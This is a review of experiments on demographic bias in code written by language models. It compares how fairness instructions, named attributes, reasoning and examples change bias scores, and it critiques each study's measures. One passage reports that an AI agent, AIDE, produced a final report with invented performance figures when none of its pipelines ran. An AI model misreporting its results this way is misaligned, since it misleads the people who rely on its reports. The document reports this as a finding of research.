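No model scored near the mean of 58.1 for the targeted instruction with reasoning. Six models scored between 40 and 47, including Qwen2.5 Coder 32B, which had scored 92.8 with no instruction. DeepSeek Coder and CodeGemma stayed above 96, so the longest prompt had almost no effect on them. Even for the six more responsive models, each sensitive attribute still appeared, on average, in more than two out of five pipelines after the models had been told not to use any.

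The three highest scores in the last column belong to models that specialise in code. Training on code may make a model worse at following a fairness instruction, though Qwen2.5 Coder is a counterexample. DeepSeek Coder and CodeGemma are also the two oldest models in the group, and nine models are too few to separate the effect of age from that of specialisation.

The general instruction seems to have made Gemma 3 27B worse, raising its pipeline score from 71.2 to 82.9, but the rise may be noise. Bui and colleagues ran the main experiment at temperature 0 and repeated the plain prompt at three higher temperatures for three of the models. (The headings for the two kinds of code appear to be swapped in their table of results, since the numbers otherwise contradict the text.) With the plain prompt, Gemma's pipeline score was 71.2 at temperature 0, 83.1 at 0.3, 82.9 at 0.7 and 67.6 at 1.0, so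 it varied by more than 12 points without any fairness instruction. The scores of Llama and CodeGemma varied by only about 5 points, so this kind of noise can't explain Llama's drop from 89.1 to 57.1 under the targeted instruction.

Bui and colleagues took their strategies from Huang and colleagues, but their general instruction leaves out the list of protected attributes that even the simplest prompt in the final version of the earlier study included. They did this deliberately because they wanted instructions that would work for any prediction task and that a user could add without already knowing about the bias. Their main results therefore show what happens when the model has to work out for itself which attributes are sensitive.

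### The request for step-by-step reasoning

Asking the models to reason helped more here than in Rabbi and colleagues' experiments on if-else functions, where it often raised the bias score. For conditional statements, adding "think step by step" to the general instruction lowered the score of eight of the nine models. Only DeepSeek Coder's score rose, from 67.9 to 79.1. The models here are mostly newer, and the prompt lacks Rabbi and colleagues' phrase "consider the condition carefully", which may have led models to write longer if-statements.

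For pipelines, the request made the targeted instruction more effective for six models and less effective for three. The largest improvement was 24 points, for Qwen3 30B A3B, and the largest deterioration was under 6 points, for CodeGemma.

These figures may not measure the full effect of reasoning, because the prompt in every condition also told the model to "only output the code, do not write a function description". A model that followed this rule strictly could not have written out any reasoning before the code. The models did not always follow it, since at least one published output, by Llama, contains some explanation as well as code. It is reasonable to infer that the rule shortened or suppressed the reasoning in some cases, though the experiment does not establish this.

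Other research suggests that such a rule can have a strong effect, depending on the model. In *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models*, Singh, Le and colleagues (2026) asked a small Qwen3 model trained to follow instructions yes-or-no questions. Its typical answer was 372 tokens (words or pieces of words) when they asked for step-by-step reasoning and 6 tokens when they asked for a direct answer. A related model trained for native reasoning kept reasoning when told not to, and the researchers had to cut its reasoning off by other means. Unlike the models writing pipelines, neither model received both requests at once.

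The comparison group is also in doubt, because models may reason without being asked. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026), Ariel, Hadad and colleagues told 29 open-weight models to answer without showing any working, but the models still gave long answers about a third of the time. Many of those answers contained reasoning, which made the measured benefit of chain-of-thought prompting look smaller. Rewording the instruction changed how often the models reasoned, and therefore which models appeared to benefit most. The questions were about mathematics and logic, but the models came from several of the same families as those in the pipeline experiments, including Gemma, Llama, Phi and Qwen. If some of the models in the pipeline experiments also reasoned without being asked, the difference between prompts with and without "step by step" would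 understate the effect of reasoning.

The models also had little room to reason. Bui and colleagues limited each answer, including both the reasoning and the code, to 512 tokens, or a few hundred words. They raised the limit to 2,048 when they tested large numbers of attributes, to leave enough room for the code. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) documents that in mathematics a low limit can cut a model off mid-argument and reduce its accuracy, though the models in those tests produce far longer chains of reasoning.

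The token limit could distort the bias score in either direction. A model might shorten its reasoning to fit the limit and overlook a sensitive column, which would raise the score. But a model that reasoned at length might run out of tokens before listing the columns. Gemma would then find fewer sensitive attributes, and the score would fall even though the model was no less biased. Bui and colleagues did not check whether the programs ran, so an unfinished script could have counted as unbiased. Repeating the experiment with a higher limit, and without the rule that models output only code, would show whether these restrictions distorted the score.

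### Listing the attributes

Bui and colleagues' most successful instruction, reported in an appendix, bans seven attributes by name, including race, sex, age and city. They tested it on four models without asking them to reason. The table compares its effect on pipelines with that of the vaguer instructions.

| Model | No instruction | General | Targeted | Named attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
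| Qwen2.5 72B | 78.7 | 74.3 | 38.1 | 2.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89.1 | 85.7 | 57.1 | 4.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.2 | 82.9 | 58.6 | 9.3 |
| CodeGemma 7B | 98.8 | 97.1 | 91.3 | 76.2 |

For the three larger models, the average score was about 80 with no instruction, 81 with the general one, 51 with the targeted one and 5 with the list. The drops to 51 and 5 are much too large to be noise of the kind that affected Gemma's scores. The targeted instruction forbids the use of sensitive attributes, and the list differs only in naming them. Since the models could leave out a column when the prompt named it, most of their failures under the targeted instruction must have come from not applying the word "sensitive" to the columns they were given. The same models could usually recognise sensitive attributes in finished code, so not knowing the term is unlikely to be the whole reason.

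The test was easy, however, because the list contained the same attributes that Bui and colleagues scored. Some entries, such as "foreigners", even looked like column headings. A model could get a perfect score by matching words, without inferring what makes an attribute sensitive. The results don't show whether it would also drop a sensitive column missing from the list, such as religion, or a permitted column that acts as a proxy for race.

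A user who writes such a list must already know which columns to exclude. Bui and colleagues suggest that software could check the generated code for sensitive attributes and warn the user, who would then ask for a new version without them. Their experiment supplied the correct list from the start, so it tested only how well the models follow the instruction once somebody has identified the columns to exclude.

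CodeGemma improved by only 23 points and still used the average forbidden attribute in three-quarters of its pipelines. Bui and colleagues attribute this to its small size, which is plausible, but it was the only small model tested. DeepSeek Coder's results also give some reason for doubt, since the targeted instruction had almost no effect on it even though it is larger than Gemma 3 27B. DeepSeek Coder was not tested with the list, which would have shown whether it couldn't identify the sensitive columns or mostly didn't follow the instruction.

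### Pipelines that the researchers ran

Bui and colleagues only read the code, so their scores don't show whether a better instruction leads to fairer predictions. In *Be Fair! Can Machine Learning Engineering Agents Adhere to Fairness Constraints?*, Richter, Stoyanovich and Schelter (2026) ran the pipelines in a smaller experiment on skin cancer. They tested two agents, AIDE and Amazon's MLZero, which use a language model to write a pipeline, run it and improve it over several rounds. Both agents mainly used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, or smaller versions of it.

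The agents had to build a classifier that tells malignant skin lesions from benign ones in photographs. A fair classifier would work equally well on light and dark skin. Richter and colleagues measured performance by AUC, the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen malignant lesion a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one. An AUC of 50% is no better than guessing. They measured unfairness by the difference between the highest and lowest AUC among the skin-tone groups.

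The task description came in four versions of increasing detail. The plainest was a dermatologist's request for a classifier, with no mention of fairness. The next added "Be fair towards skin tone." The third stated that the difference in AUC between light and dark skin should be as small as possible without harming overall performance. The most detailed version also suggested techniques, such as giving some groups of images more weight in training. Each agent attempted each version seven times.

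More detailed instructions changed AIDE's code. With the plain request or the short appeal to fairness, none of its pipelines read the skin-tone column. When the instruction defined fairness as a small difference in AUC, three of the seven pipelines measured the difference correctly and tried to reduce it. All seven did so when the instruction suggested techniques. MLZero responded less. About half of its pipelines used skin tone as an ordinary input with the plain request, and this continued when the prompt asked for fairness. After the most detailed instruction, only two of seven adjusted the weights by skin tone.

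But the classifiers did not become fairer. Richter and colleagues found that the AUC for images of the darkest skin was often close to that of random guessing, and giving those images more weight did not help the classifier recognise cancer in them. Pipelines written by experts did better on both accuracy and fairness, so better results were possible. Each instruction was tried only seven times, and results varied widely between attempts, so the experiment could have missed a small improvement.

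The short appeal to fairness named the sensitive attribute, as the successful list by Bui and colleagues did, yet AIDE's pipelines ignored it. The list probably worked better because it also gave the model an exact instruction that was easy to follow, to leave out a column, whereas "Be fair towards skin tone" doesn't specify what fairness requires. Leaving out the skin-tone column would not have been enough in this task anyway, because the photographs show skin tone and the pipeline needs the column to check its results for each group.

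The agents' own reports were not reliable without running the code. Many of AIDE's scripts failed to run until Richter and colleagues repaired the agent's software. In some of the earlier runs, no pipeline worked, but AIDE still produced a final report with invented performance figures.

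## Experiments that run generated functions on altered personal records

The Huang and Ling teams ran if-else functions on invented people, while Chen's team used records of real people. When the prompt identified the protected attribute, GPT-4o's measured bias on that attribute disappeared. This result is much better than their own conclusions suggest.

GPT-4o dates from 2024 and is well behind the best models of late 2026. OpenAI (2026) announced in January that it would remove the model from ChatGPT the following month. Chen and colleagues also tested Google's Gemini, but they used only one prompt and didn't state the version.

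### The test and its threshold

The functions make three kinds of decision, and each uses the columns of a well-known dataset.

| Dataset | Decision | Records tested | Attributes treated as sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | Is this loan applicant a good risk? | 1,000 | sex |
| Adult | Does this person earn over $50,000 a year? | 26,904 | age, sex, race, region, marital status |
| COMPAS | Will this defendant reoffend within two years? | 2,539 | age, sex, race |

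The model wrote 100 functions for each dataset and prompt, so a score of 78% means 78 functions. A function counts as biased if altering the attribute changes the outcome for more than 10% of people. For age, Chen and colleagues sort people into groups (a 20-year-old in the Adult data becomes "Youth") and then replace each person's group with every other group in turn.

The percentage of people affected is an established measure. In *Fairness Testing*, Galhotra, Brun and Meliou (2017) measured a program's discrimination by the fraction of inputs whose output changes with the sensitive attribute. Chen and colleagues chose the 10% cut-off themselves, basing it loosely on the US four-fifths rule.

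The 10% cut-off and the four-fifths rule can give different results, because the rule compares the selection rates of whole groups (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). Suppose a function approves 100 of the 1,000 loan applicants when every record is marked "male", but only 50 of those 100 when every record is marked "female". Only 5% of outcomes change, so the function passes the 10% test. Yet the approval rate for women is half the rate for men, which fails the four-fifths rule. A function that approved equal numbers of men and women by different criteria would satisfy the four-fifths rule but might fail the 10% test. The US agency responsible for the rule is close to withdrawing the guidelines that contain it, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

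Chen and colleagues don't report scores at other thresholds, so it is unclear how many functions would change category at 5% or 15%.

### Four ways of offering the attributes

Every prompt lists the columns in the dataset. The prompts differ in how the model is to choose among them:

- **Use all:** the model must use every column.
- **Free choice:** the model picks the columns that it considers essential.
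- **Needs first:** the model says which attributes the decision requires, then sees the columns and chooses.
- **Attribute named:** the prompt defines protected attributes and names one, then continues as in "needs first".

Chen and colleagues tried the "use all" prompt only on German Credit, where 62% of GPT-4o's functions were biased on sex, compared with 21% when the model could choose which attributes to use. The prompt said that the model needed to use every attribute, so the 62% reflects that instruction as well as any tendency to discriminate. Chen and colleagues instead describe the model as forcing itself to use attributes that it considers unnecessary.

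Free choice did not reduce the influence of every personal characteristic. The share of credit functions in which age changed more than 10% of outcomes rose from 85% to 94%, probably because each input carries more weight when a function has fewer of them. Chen and colleagues do not count this rise as bias, because they treat only sex as sensitive on this dataset. They base that choice on the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights and Germany's General Equal Treatment Act, although both also prohibit age discrimination.

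The table gives the percentage of biased functions for the other prompts.

| Dataset and attribute | Gemini, free choice | GPT-4o, free choice | GPT-4o, needs first | GPT-4o, attribute named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit: sex | 32 | 21 | 1 | 0 |
| Adult: age | 100 | 99 | 93 | 0 |
| Adult: sex | 84 | 78 | 36 | 0 |
| Adult: race | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Adult: region | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Adult: marital status | 93 | 93 | 87 | 0 |
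| COMPAS: age | 75 | 82 | 86 | 0 |
| COMPAS: sex | 69 | 74 | 58 | 0 |
| COMPAS: race | 20 | 7 | 80 | 0 |

When given a free choice, both models nearly always wrote functions whose income decision depended on age and marital status, and never wrote one in which it measurably depended on race. Huang and colleagues also found very little race bias in functions of this kind. Age may have scored higher than sex partly because of how the test works. Each person in the Adult data has one alternative sex but five alternative age groups, so there are more chances for a change in age to alter the result. The number of values can't explain the whole pattern, though, because race also has several and scored zero.

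Asking GPT-4o what it needed before showing it the columns had mixed effects. Sex bias fell on all three datasets, while bias by age and marital status hardly changed. Race bias on COMPAS rose from 7% to 80%. Chen and colleagues suggest that the benefit was limited because the available columns influenced the model more than its own initial list did. This can't account for the rise in race bias, since the "free choice" prompt offered the same columns. Perhaps a model that starts by considering what predicts reoffending comes up with demographic factors and then looks for them in the data. This is a guess, since the published results don't include the model's initial lists.

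### Naming one attribute at a time

The score fell to zero in all nine cases when the prompt named the attribute. The prompt did not forbid anything, so GPT-4o could still have used the attribute.

The comparison with "needs first" is the most informative in the study because the two prompts have the same structure apart from the definition and the name. Adding these reduced age bias on Adult from 93% to zero and race bias on COMPAS from 80% to zero. Bui and colleagues also got single-digit scores from three larger models by listing the forbidden columns for a pipeline. Huang and colleagues got weaker results from naming attributes, but they named six at once, used older models and counted a function as biased if a single answer changed.

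A count of zero biased functions does not prove that the functions ignored the attribute, because a function that lets sex decide the outcome for 9% of people is scored the same as one that never reads it. Chen and colleagues write that GPT-4o tended to avoid the named attribute entirely, which is plausible, but the scores alone are not enough to show it. Even under the study's definition of bias, finding zero biased functions out of 100 is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.

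More seriously, the prompt template names only one attribute, and Chen and colleagues report no scores for any other attribute in the same functions. When the prompt named sex, the functions for the Adult data may still have relied on age and marital status, perhaps even more heavily, as the credit functions did with age when the model was free to drop other columns. The altered records for age and marital status already existed, so this would have been easy to check. The nine zeros therefore don't show that GPT-4o wrote a single income function free of all five kinds of bias. A prompt that named all five attributes might have achieved this, but the experiment didn't include one.

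Chen and colleagues conclude that these results highlight "the limitations of prompt-only approaches" and justify more structured remedies. That conclusion fits the "free choice" and "needs first" prompts well, but the named-attribute prompt left no measured bias for another remedy to remove. They then omitted that prompt from their comparison of remedies, which started from the "free choice" prompt. A better reason for caution, as with Bui and colleagues' list, would be that the user has to know which attributes to name.

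### Step-by-step reasoning and worked examples

The remedies in that comparison were added to the "free choice" prompt. The chain-of-thought prompt asked which attributes to use and which to avoid. It required a short section of reasoning before the code, whereas Bui and colleagues instructed their models to output only code. The few-shot prompt included three functions that had passed the bias test, and a combined prompt included three examples with both reasoning and code.

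The table leaves out race and region, which scored 7% or less from the start and did not rise with any of these prompts.

| Dataset and attribute | Free choice | Few-shot | Chain of thought | Examples with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit: sex | 21 | 15 | 10 | 0 |
| Adult: age | 99 | 92 | 89 | 6 |
| Adult: sex | 78 | 41 | 5 | 0 |
| Adult: marital status | 93 | 79 | 8 | 2 |
| COMPAS: age | 82 | 86 | 82 | 7 |
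| COMPAS: sex | 74 | 42 | 21 | 0 |

Chain-of-thought prompting nearly eliminated sex and marital-status bias on the Adult data but left age bias at 89%, perhaps because the model is less likely to treat age as a protected attribute. Examples without reasoning were less effective, roughly halving sex bias on Adult and COMPAS. Some of the smaller changes could be chance. With 100 functions per setting, a fall from 21% to 15% is well within random variation, and Chen and colleagues report no significance tests.

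For sex on COMPAS, the chain-of-thought score is 21% in the paper's results table but 11% in its text. Either figure is a large improvement on 74%.

These results are much better than those of Rabbi and colleagues, whose request to think step by step and "ensure fairness" often increased bias. The specific questions in the chain-of-thought prompt may be the reason. The "needs first" prompt also asked GPT-4o which attributes it needed, but not which it should avoid, and it left marital-status bias at 87%, compared with 8% for chain-of-thought prompting. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, too, asking for reasoning helped most models only when the prompt also told them to look for attributes to avoid. The two prompts in this study are not perfectly comparable, because the "needs first" prompt asked its question before the model saw the columns. The "needs first" prompt also did better than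 chain-of-thought prompting on German Credit, scoring 1% against 10%.

Worked examples with reasoning brought every score down to 7% or less, including those for age. Chen and colleagues credit the explicit reasoning, but the examples also identify the protected attribute. The first one's reasoning begins "Sex is a protected attribute and is not necessary for this task". GPT-4o therefore received the same information that had been enough to produce a score of zero without examples. To isolate the effect of the reasoning, researchers would need examples that explain the choice of inputs without identifying the protected attribute. Two of the three examples also keep the attribute as a minor input, which may be why a few functions still failed the test on age and marital status.

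Chen and colleagues also tried a system of three agents that write, audit and repair the code using measured bias. This brought every score to 6% or less except for age on Adult, which remained at 47%.

### How many people a function affects

Running the functions on real records allows an estimate of how much an attribute affects the outcome, as well as whether it does. For each person in the Adult data, Chen and colleagues found the smallest change in an attribute that altered the outcome, expressed as a fraction of the number of possible values. They recorded a 1 if no change altered the outcome, so a lower average means a stronger influence. The averages were 0.998 for race, 0.997 for region, 0.835 for sex, 0.707 for age and 0.569 for marital status.

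This ranking depends partly on how many values an attribute has. A change of sex that alters the outcome always counts as 1/2, because there are two values. If *p* is the average share of people whose outcome depends on sex, the published figure implies

1 − *p* + *p*/2 = 0.835, so *p* = 0.33

So in an average function, the outcome depended on sex for about a third of people, far more than the 10% threshold. Marital status has seven values in this dataset, so the same calculation with 1/7 gives about 50%. For age, which has six groups, the share is at least 35% and could be close to the share for sex, even though the published averages look quite different.

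The share of biased functions and the number of people they affect can also move in opposite directions. Chen and colleagues repeated the "free choice" prompt with web search switched on. For sex bias on COMPAS, the share of biased functions fell from 74% to 48%, but more functions affected a high percentage of defendants. For sex bias on Adult, the share barely changed, from 78% to 73%, while the average function affected fewer people. The share also fell from 93% to 22% for marital status on Adult and rose from 82% to 100% for age on COMPAS, although Chen and colleagues describe the latter as unchanged in the text.

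Testing only on real records can miss discrimination against people who are rare in the data, as Galhotra and colleagues warned. A function that rejects only widowed women over 65 might affect too few people to reach the threshold, whereas the tests by Huang and colleagues would count it as biased if they included that combination.

Chen and colleagues removed duplicates, which reduced COMPAS from 11,001 records to 2,539. A profile shared by many defendants therefore counts only once, and the resulting percentages describe distinct profiles rather than people. Changing a single column can also create implausible records. The Adult data include a "relationship" column with values such as "husband" and "wife", so changing a man's sex can produce a female husband. A function that favours husbands gives both versions of that record the same answer because both say "husband", so the test detects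 no bias on sex.

The datasets are old and narrow. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (Fabris, Messina and colleagues, 2022) traces the Adult data to a US survey from March 1994 and the COMPAS data to a single Florida county. German Credit covers people who received loans between 1973 and 1975. Its records don't reveal the borrowers' sex, because one code covers both women who are or have been married and single men. This flaw matters little here because the test runs every record as both a man and a woman, so the result is the same whichever label was correct.

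The experiments covered only two models and three datasets, so they don't show how other models would behave or whether the pattern holds for decisions such as hiring or medical treatment. Gemini's scores were close to GPT-4o's in most cases, but only with the "free choice" prompt, so the evidence that naming the attribute works comes only from GPT-4o. All three datasets include the outcomes that the functions try to predict, but Chen and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so we don't know whether the functions with no measured bias made sensible decisions. A function that rejected every applicant would have scored zero for every attribute.

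## Studies of the reasoning that comes before the code

Most of the experiments described so far combined the request for reasoning with wording about fairness, so they can't show the effect of reasoning alone. Sun and colleagues left fairness out of their main prompts. They had nine models write decision-making functions with reasoning switched on and off, then examined both the reasoning and the code. Bias fell sharply with reasoning, but so did code quality, and much of the improvement may come from functions so broken that the scoring tool couldn't detect their bias.

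### Nine models with reasoning on and off

The FairCoder tasks by Du and colleagues cover 540 occupations, 320 university subjects and 95 medical treatments. After the example of fair code, each prompt gives the opening lines of a new function, with a list of attributes, some of them sensitive. Sun and colleagues used ten versions of each prompt, each with the attributes in a different order.

Five of the nine models have no native reasoning. The researchers turned reasoning on for these by adding only a request to think step by step, and turned it off by asking for the code directly. The other four, which reason natively, are three sizes of Qwen3 and a small Llama model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained to imitate its reasoning model R1. Qwen3 has a setting that turns reasoning off. For the DeepSeek model, the researchers inserted an empty block where the reasoning would normally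 go. The models date from 2023 to 2025, and the largest has 32 billion parameters.

Sun and colleagues give the bias rate as a fraction, so a rate of 0.64 means 64% of functions. For code quality, they used Pylint, a tool that checks Python code for errors and poor style without running it. By default, it calculates

score = 10 − 10 × (5 × errors + other complaints) ÷ statements

A 20-statement function with one error and three style issues would score 6 out of 10. Sun and colleagues report quality on a scale from 0 to 1, so this function would presumably get 0.6. The score doesn't measure whether a hiring function picks suitable candidates.

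### Less bias and lower quality

With reasoning, the average bias rate fell from 0.64 to 0.40 and average quality fell from 0.72 to 0.59. Medical treatment was the most biased task in both conditions, though its rate fell from 0.81 to 0.54. The rate fell from 0.64 to 0.37 for college admission and from 0.42 to 0.25 for hiring. Sun and colleagues also measured how evenly functions distributed points among groups. This hardly changed, so reasoning made biased functions less common but did not reduce the severity of their bias.

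The table lists the models in order of how much their bias rate fell.

| Model | Type of reasoning | Bias rate, off | Bias rate, on | Quality, off | Quality, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | prompted | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.80 | 0.27 |
| CodeLlama 7B | prompted | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.14 |
| Qwen3 32B | native | 0.56 | 0.07 | 0.83 | 0.47 |
| DeepSeek Coder 7B | prompted | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
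| Llama 3.1 8B | prompted | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3 14B | native | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 7B | prompted | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 8B | native | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3 8B | native | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.82 |

The paper gives the quality figures for Llama 3.1 in the opposite order, as a rise from 0.73 to 0.77. This is almost certainly a mistake, because the model's quality fell on all three tasks and Sun and colleagues elsewhere give 0.73 as its score with reasoning.

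The bias rate fell for eight of the nine models, which is unlikely to be chance (*p* = 0.012). Sun and colleagues also conclude that prompted reasoning reduces bias more than native reasoning does. The average bias rate fell from 0.68 to 0.37 for the five prompted models and from 0.59 to 0.44 for the four native ones. But most of the native models' fall came from Qwen3 32B, which had the largest proportional fall of any model. The average for the other three fell only from 0.59 to 0.56, and one of them, Qwen3 8B, got slightly worse.

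Sun and colleagues suggest that native reasoning helps less because developers train it mainly to improve task performance, not fairness. This may be true, but the comparison is hard to interpret because three of the five prompted models also began to write much worse code.

### Whether broken code explains the improvement

The four models whose bias fell most are also the four whose quality fell most, and they account for 87% of the total fall in bias. Among the four models whose quality did not fall, the average bias rate fell only from 0.61 to 0.57. If Llama 3.1, which lost a little quality, is included, the average fell from 0.61 to 0.56.

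Sun and colleagues describe this pattern as a trade-off. They think reasoning probably draws a model's attention towards demographic attributes and fairness, and away from writing correct code. They don't test this explanation, and another possible explanation is that the scoring tool counts broken code as fair.

The algorithm that Du and colleagues published starts with an empty list of scores, searches for lines that mention the sensitive attribute, and reads the number of points from the line below each one. If it finds no points, it counts the function as unbiased. This makes sense for a complete function that ignores gender, which Du and colleagues treat as a refusal to use the attribute.

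The same procedure would presumably find no bias in a function that breaks off before using gender, or in an answer that describes the function in prose without writing it. It might also miss bias in a complete function with an unusual format, such as one that looks up each group's bonus in a table. The tool's high agreement with human annotators doesn't rule out these errors, because Du and colleagues checked it on code from an experiment with no reasoning condition. The claim that broken code lowered the bias rate is an inference from how the tool works, since Sun and colleagues did not run the functions or report how many were incomplete.

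A rough calculation shows how large the effect could be. Suppose that reasoning ruins some of a model's functions but doesn't change its tendency to write biased rules, and that every ruined function gets zero for quality and counts as unbiased. The bias rate should then fall in proportion to quality. CodeLlama's quality with reasoning was 30% of its quality without it, so its bias rate should have fallen from 0.78 to about 0.23.

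| Model | Bias rate, off | Expected from ruined functions alone | Reported, on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 0.80 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 0.78 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.07 |
| DeepSeek Coder 7B | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.36 |

On these assumptions, ruined functions would explain nearly all of the improvement for CodeLlama, most of it for Llama 2 and DeepSeek Coder, and only half of it for Qwen3 32B. Qwen3 32B is therefore the model most likely to have become less biased. It would be odd, though, for native reasoning to help this model so much when it did little for the two smaller versions.

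The assumptions are crude, and one result goes against them. Without reasoning, Qwen3 14B's medical functions scored only 0.22 for quality, yet the tool classified 97% of them as biased. Functions can evidently score low on quality and still be complete enough to discriminate. The simplest way to settle this would be to recalculate the bias rate using only functions that run, as some other research groups do.

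### From biased reasoning to biased code

Sun and colleagues next asked whether biased reasoning leads to biased code. They collected each model's reasoning trace, the text it writes before the code, and had OpenAI's GPT-5.1 classify the trace as biased or unbiased. They compared these labels with the results for the finished functions.

To check GPT-5.1's labels, human annotators classified 216 traces, and their labels matched GPT-5.1's on 81.94% of them. The sample had 54 traces from each combination of biased or unbiased reasoning with biased or unbiased code, so GPT-5.1 had labeled half of the traces biased.

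The published figures also indicate which way the errors went. Agreement of 81.94% means 39 disagreements. Sun and colleagues report an F1 score of 84.71%, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. If *t* is the number of biased traces that GPT-5.1 identified correctly, then

F1 = 2*t* ÷ (2*t* + 39) = 0.8471, so *t* = 108

The annotators must have agreed with all 108 labels of "biased", so all 39 disagreements must concern traces that GPT-5.1 had called unbiased. That means the annotators saw bias in more than a third of those traces. This assumes that the F1 score refers to the detection of biased traces, as it appears to elsewhere in the paper.

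This weakens the study's finding that unbiased reasoning often leads to biased code, because some of that reasoning was probably biased in ways GPT-5.1 missed.

The other main finding is that biased reasoning is strongly associated with biased code. The clearest example is reportedly medical treatment, where GPT-5.1 classified 74.3% of traces as biased. Sun and colleagues write that biased reasoning led to biased code "in 56.1% of the cases", but this wording is ambiguous.

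The more natural reading is that 56.1% of the biased traces led to biased code. Biased functions that came from biased traces would then make up 42% of all medical functions. But 54% of medical functions were biased, so the other 12 percentage points would have to come from unbiased traces, nearly half of which would also have led to biased code. On this reading, biased reasoning made little difference to whether the code was biased.

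The figure could also mean that 56.1% of all medical traces were biased and led to biased code. In that case, three-quarters of biased traces led to biased code, a much stronger association. But the overall rate of biased code would then have to be at least 56.1%, slightly more than the 54% reported. A difference in how the two figures were averaged could explain a gap of this size.

Even a strong association would not prove that the reasoning causes the bias. A trace is often a first draft of the function, so a model inclined to give men an extra point may write that rule in both the trace and the code. ProbeDebias, a repair method in the same paper, provides better evidence of causation, because rewriting the biased traces led the models to write less biased code.

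A model can state a concern about fairness and still write discriminatory code. In one example, a model wrote a function to score applicants for a course that trains computer teachers. Its reasoning included the sentence "I should be cautious about bias", and it aimed to avoid disadvantaging any group unfairly. But the function gave an extra point to anyone who was male or whose race was recorded as "minority" or "underrepresented", so only women from other racial groups did not get the point.

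This rule may be an attempt at fairness, since men are often a minority in teaching and the racial categories also seem chosen to help underrepresented groups. Du and colleagues saw something similar in GPT models, which gave female candidates more points and justified this as promoting gender diversity. The scoring tool counts any difference between groups as bias, whatever the purpose. A model can therefore reason about fairness and still write a biased function, because it treats fairness as compensating some groups rather than ignoring the attribute.

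### Reasoning length, temperature and the order of attributes

Sun and colleagues also varied three settings for one model of each type. Llama 3.1 8B, which reasoned only because it was prompted to, became less biased with every change, but its code also got worse.

| Change | Bias rate | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on reasoning raised from 64 to 2,048 tokens | 0.56 → 0.35 | 0.63 → 0.46 |
| Temperature raised from 0 to 1 | 0.51 → 0.43 | 0.71 → 0.65 |
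| Sensitive attributes moved from the start of the list to the end | 0.504 → 0.437 | 0.652 → 0.635 |

Longer reasoning had the largest effect but also the largest drawback, so the doubt about broken functions in the main experiment applies here too. The result is also relevant to the pipeline experiments by Bui and colleagues, who limited reasoning and code to a combined 512 tokens. A higher limit might have lowered the bias scores of models like Llama, but not necessarily because the models wrote fairer code.

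Moving the sensitive attributes barely reduced quality, so broken code is a less likely explanation for the effect of that change. Perhaps the model works through the list in order and has enough criteria by the time it reaches the end. That would fit Bui and colleagues' finding that models use fewer sensitive attributes in if-else rules when they have more alternatives.

These settings barely affected Qwen3 8B, the native reasoner. Its bias rate stayed between 0.62 and 0.66 at every reasoning length and between 0.62 and 0.64 at every temperature. It rose slightly, from 0.663 to 0.684, when the sensitive attributes came last. Quality stayed at about 0.8 throughout. With only one model of each type, the experiment can't show whether native reasoning is responsible for this stability.

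### Adding an instruction against bias

The main experiment tested reasoning without any mention of fairness. Sun and colleagues also kept reasoning on and added anti-bias prompts from Huang and colleagues, as a comparison for their repair method. They tested two of these prompts, one chain-of-thought and one few-shot, on five models.

The chain-of-thought prompt lowered the average bias rate from 0.56 to 0.19 and average quality from 0.77 to 0.69. The few-shot prompt lowered bias about as much, to 0.20, but lowered quality more, to 0.55.

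| Model | Bias rate, reasoning only | Bias rate, with chain-of-thought prompt against bias | Quality, reasoning only | Quality, with chain-of-thought prompt against bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.59 | 0.10 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.64 | 0.07 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.51 | 0.16 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 7B | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 8B | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.73 | 0.71 |

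Qwen3 14B had the most convincing result, because its bias rate fell by 49 points with no loss of quality. Reasoning alone had lowered it by only 12 points. Qwen3 8B also improved greatly, although reasoning alone had made it slightly worse. For these two models, being told what to consider mattered far more than whether they reasoned.

These results contrast with those on SocialBias-Bench, where asking older models to think step by step and ensure fairness often increased bias. The difference may be due to the newer models, the prompts or the tasks. Sun and colleagues did not test the instruction with reasoning switched off, so it is unclear whether the instruction works without reasoning.

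### Reasoning in tasks other than coding

Research on other tasks gives mixed results, sometimes for the same models. Pan, Daly and colleagues (2026), in *Does Thinking Help Fairness?*, asked three reasoning models to predict income, reoffending or credit-card default directly from a short description of a person, instead of writing a function. Each description came in two versions that differed only in sex or race.

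The two versions received different answers in 1.7% of pairs without reasoning and 8.6% with it. Reasoning removed the difference in 620 pairs but created one in 3,508, and it created more differences than it removed for every combination of model and dataset.

One of the three models was Qwen3 32B, whose bias rate in code had fallen from 0.56 to 0.07 with reasoning. In these direct decisions, the share of pairs in which it gave different answers roughly tripled with reasoning, from 1.8% to 5.6%. Pan and colleagues also found that prompting Llama 3.1 8B to reason did more harm than good, although the same kind of prompt had reduced bias in its code.

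The two results needn't contradict each other. A function applies one rule to everybody, so if the model leaves sex out of the rule, the function treats men and women alike. In a direct decision, the model reasons about each person separately, and changing a single word can alter a long chain of reasoning. Pan and colleagues always used the model's most probable next word, so random sampling can't be the cause, but sensitivity to wording could be.

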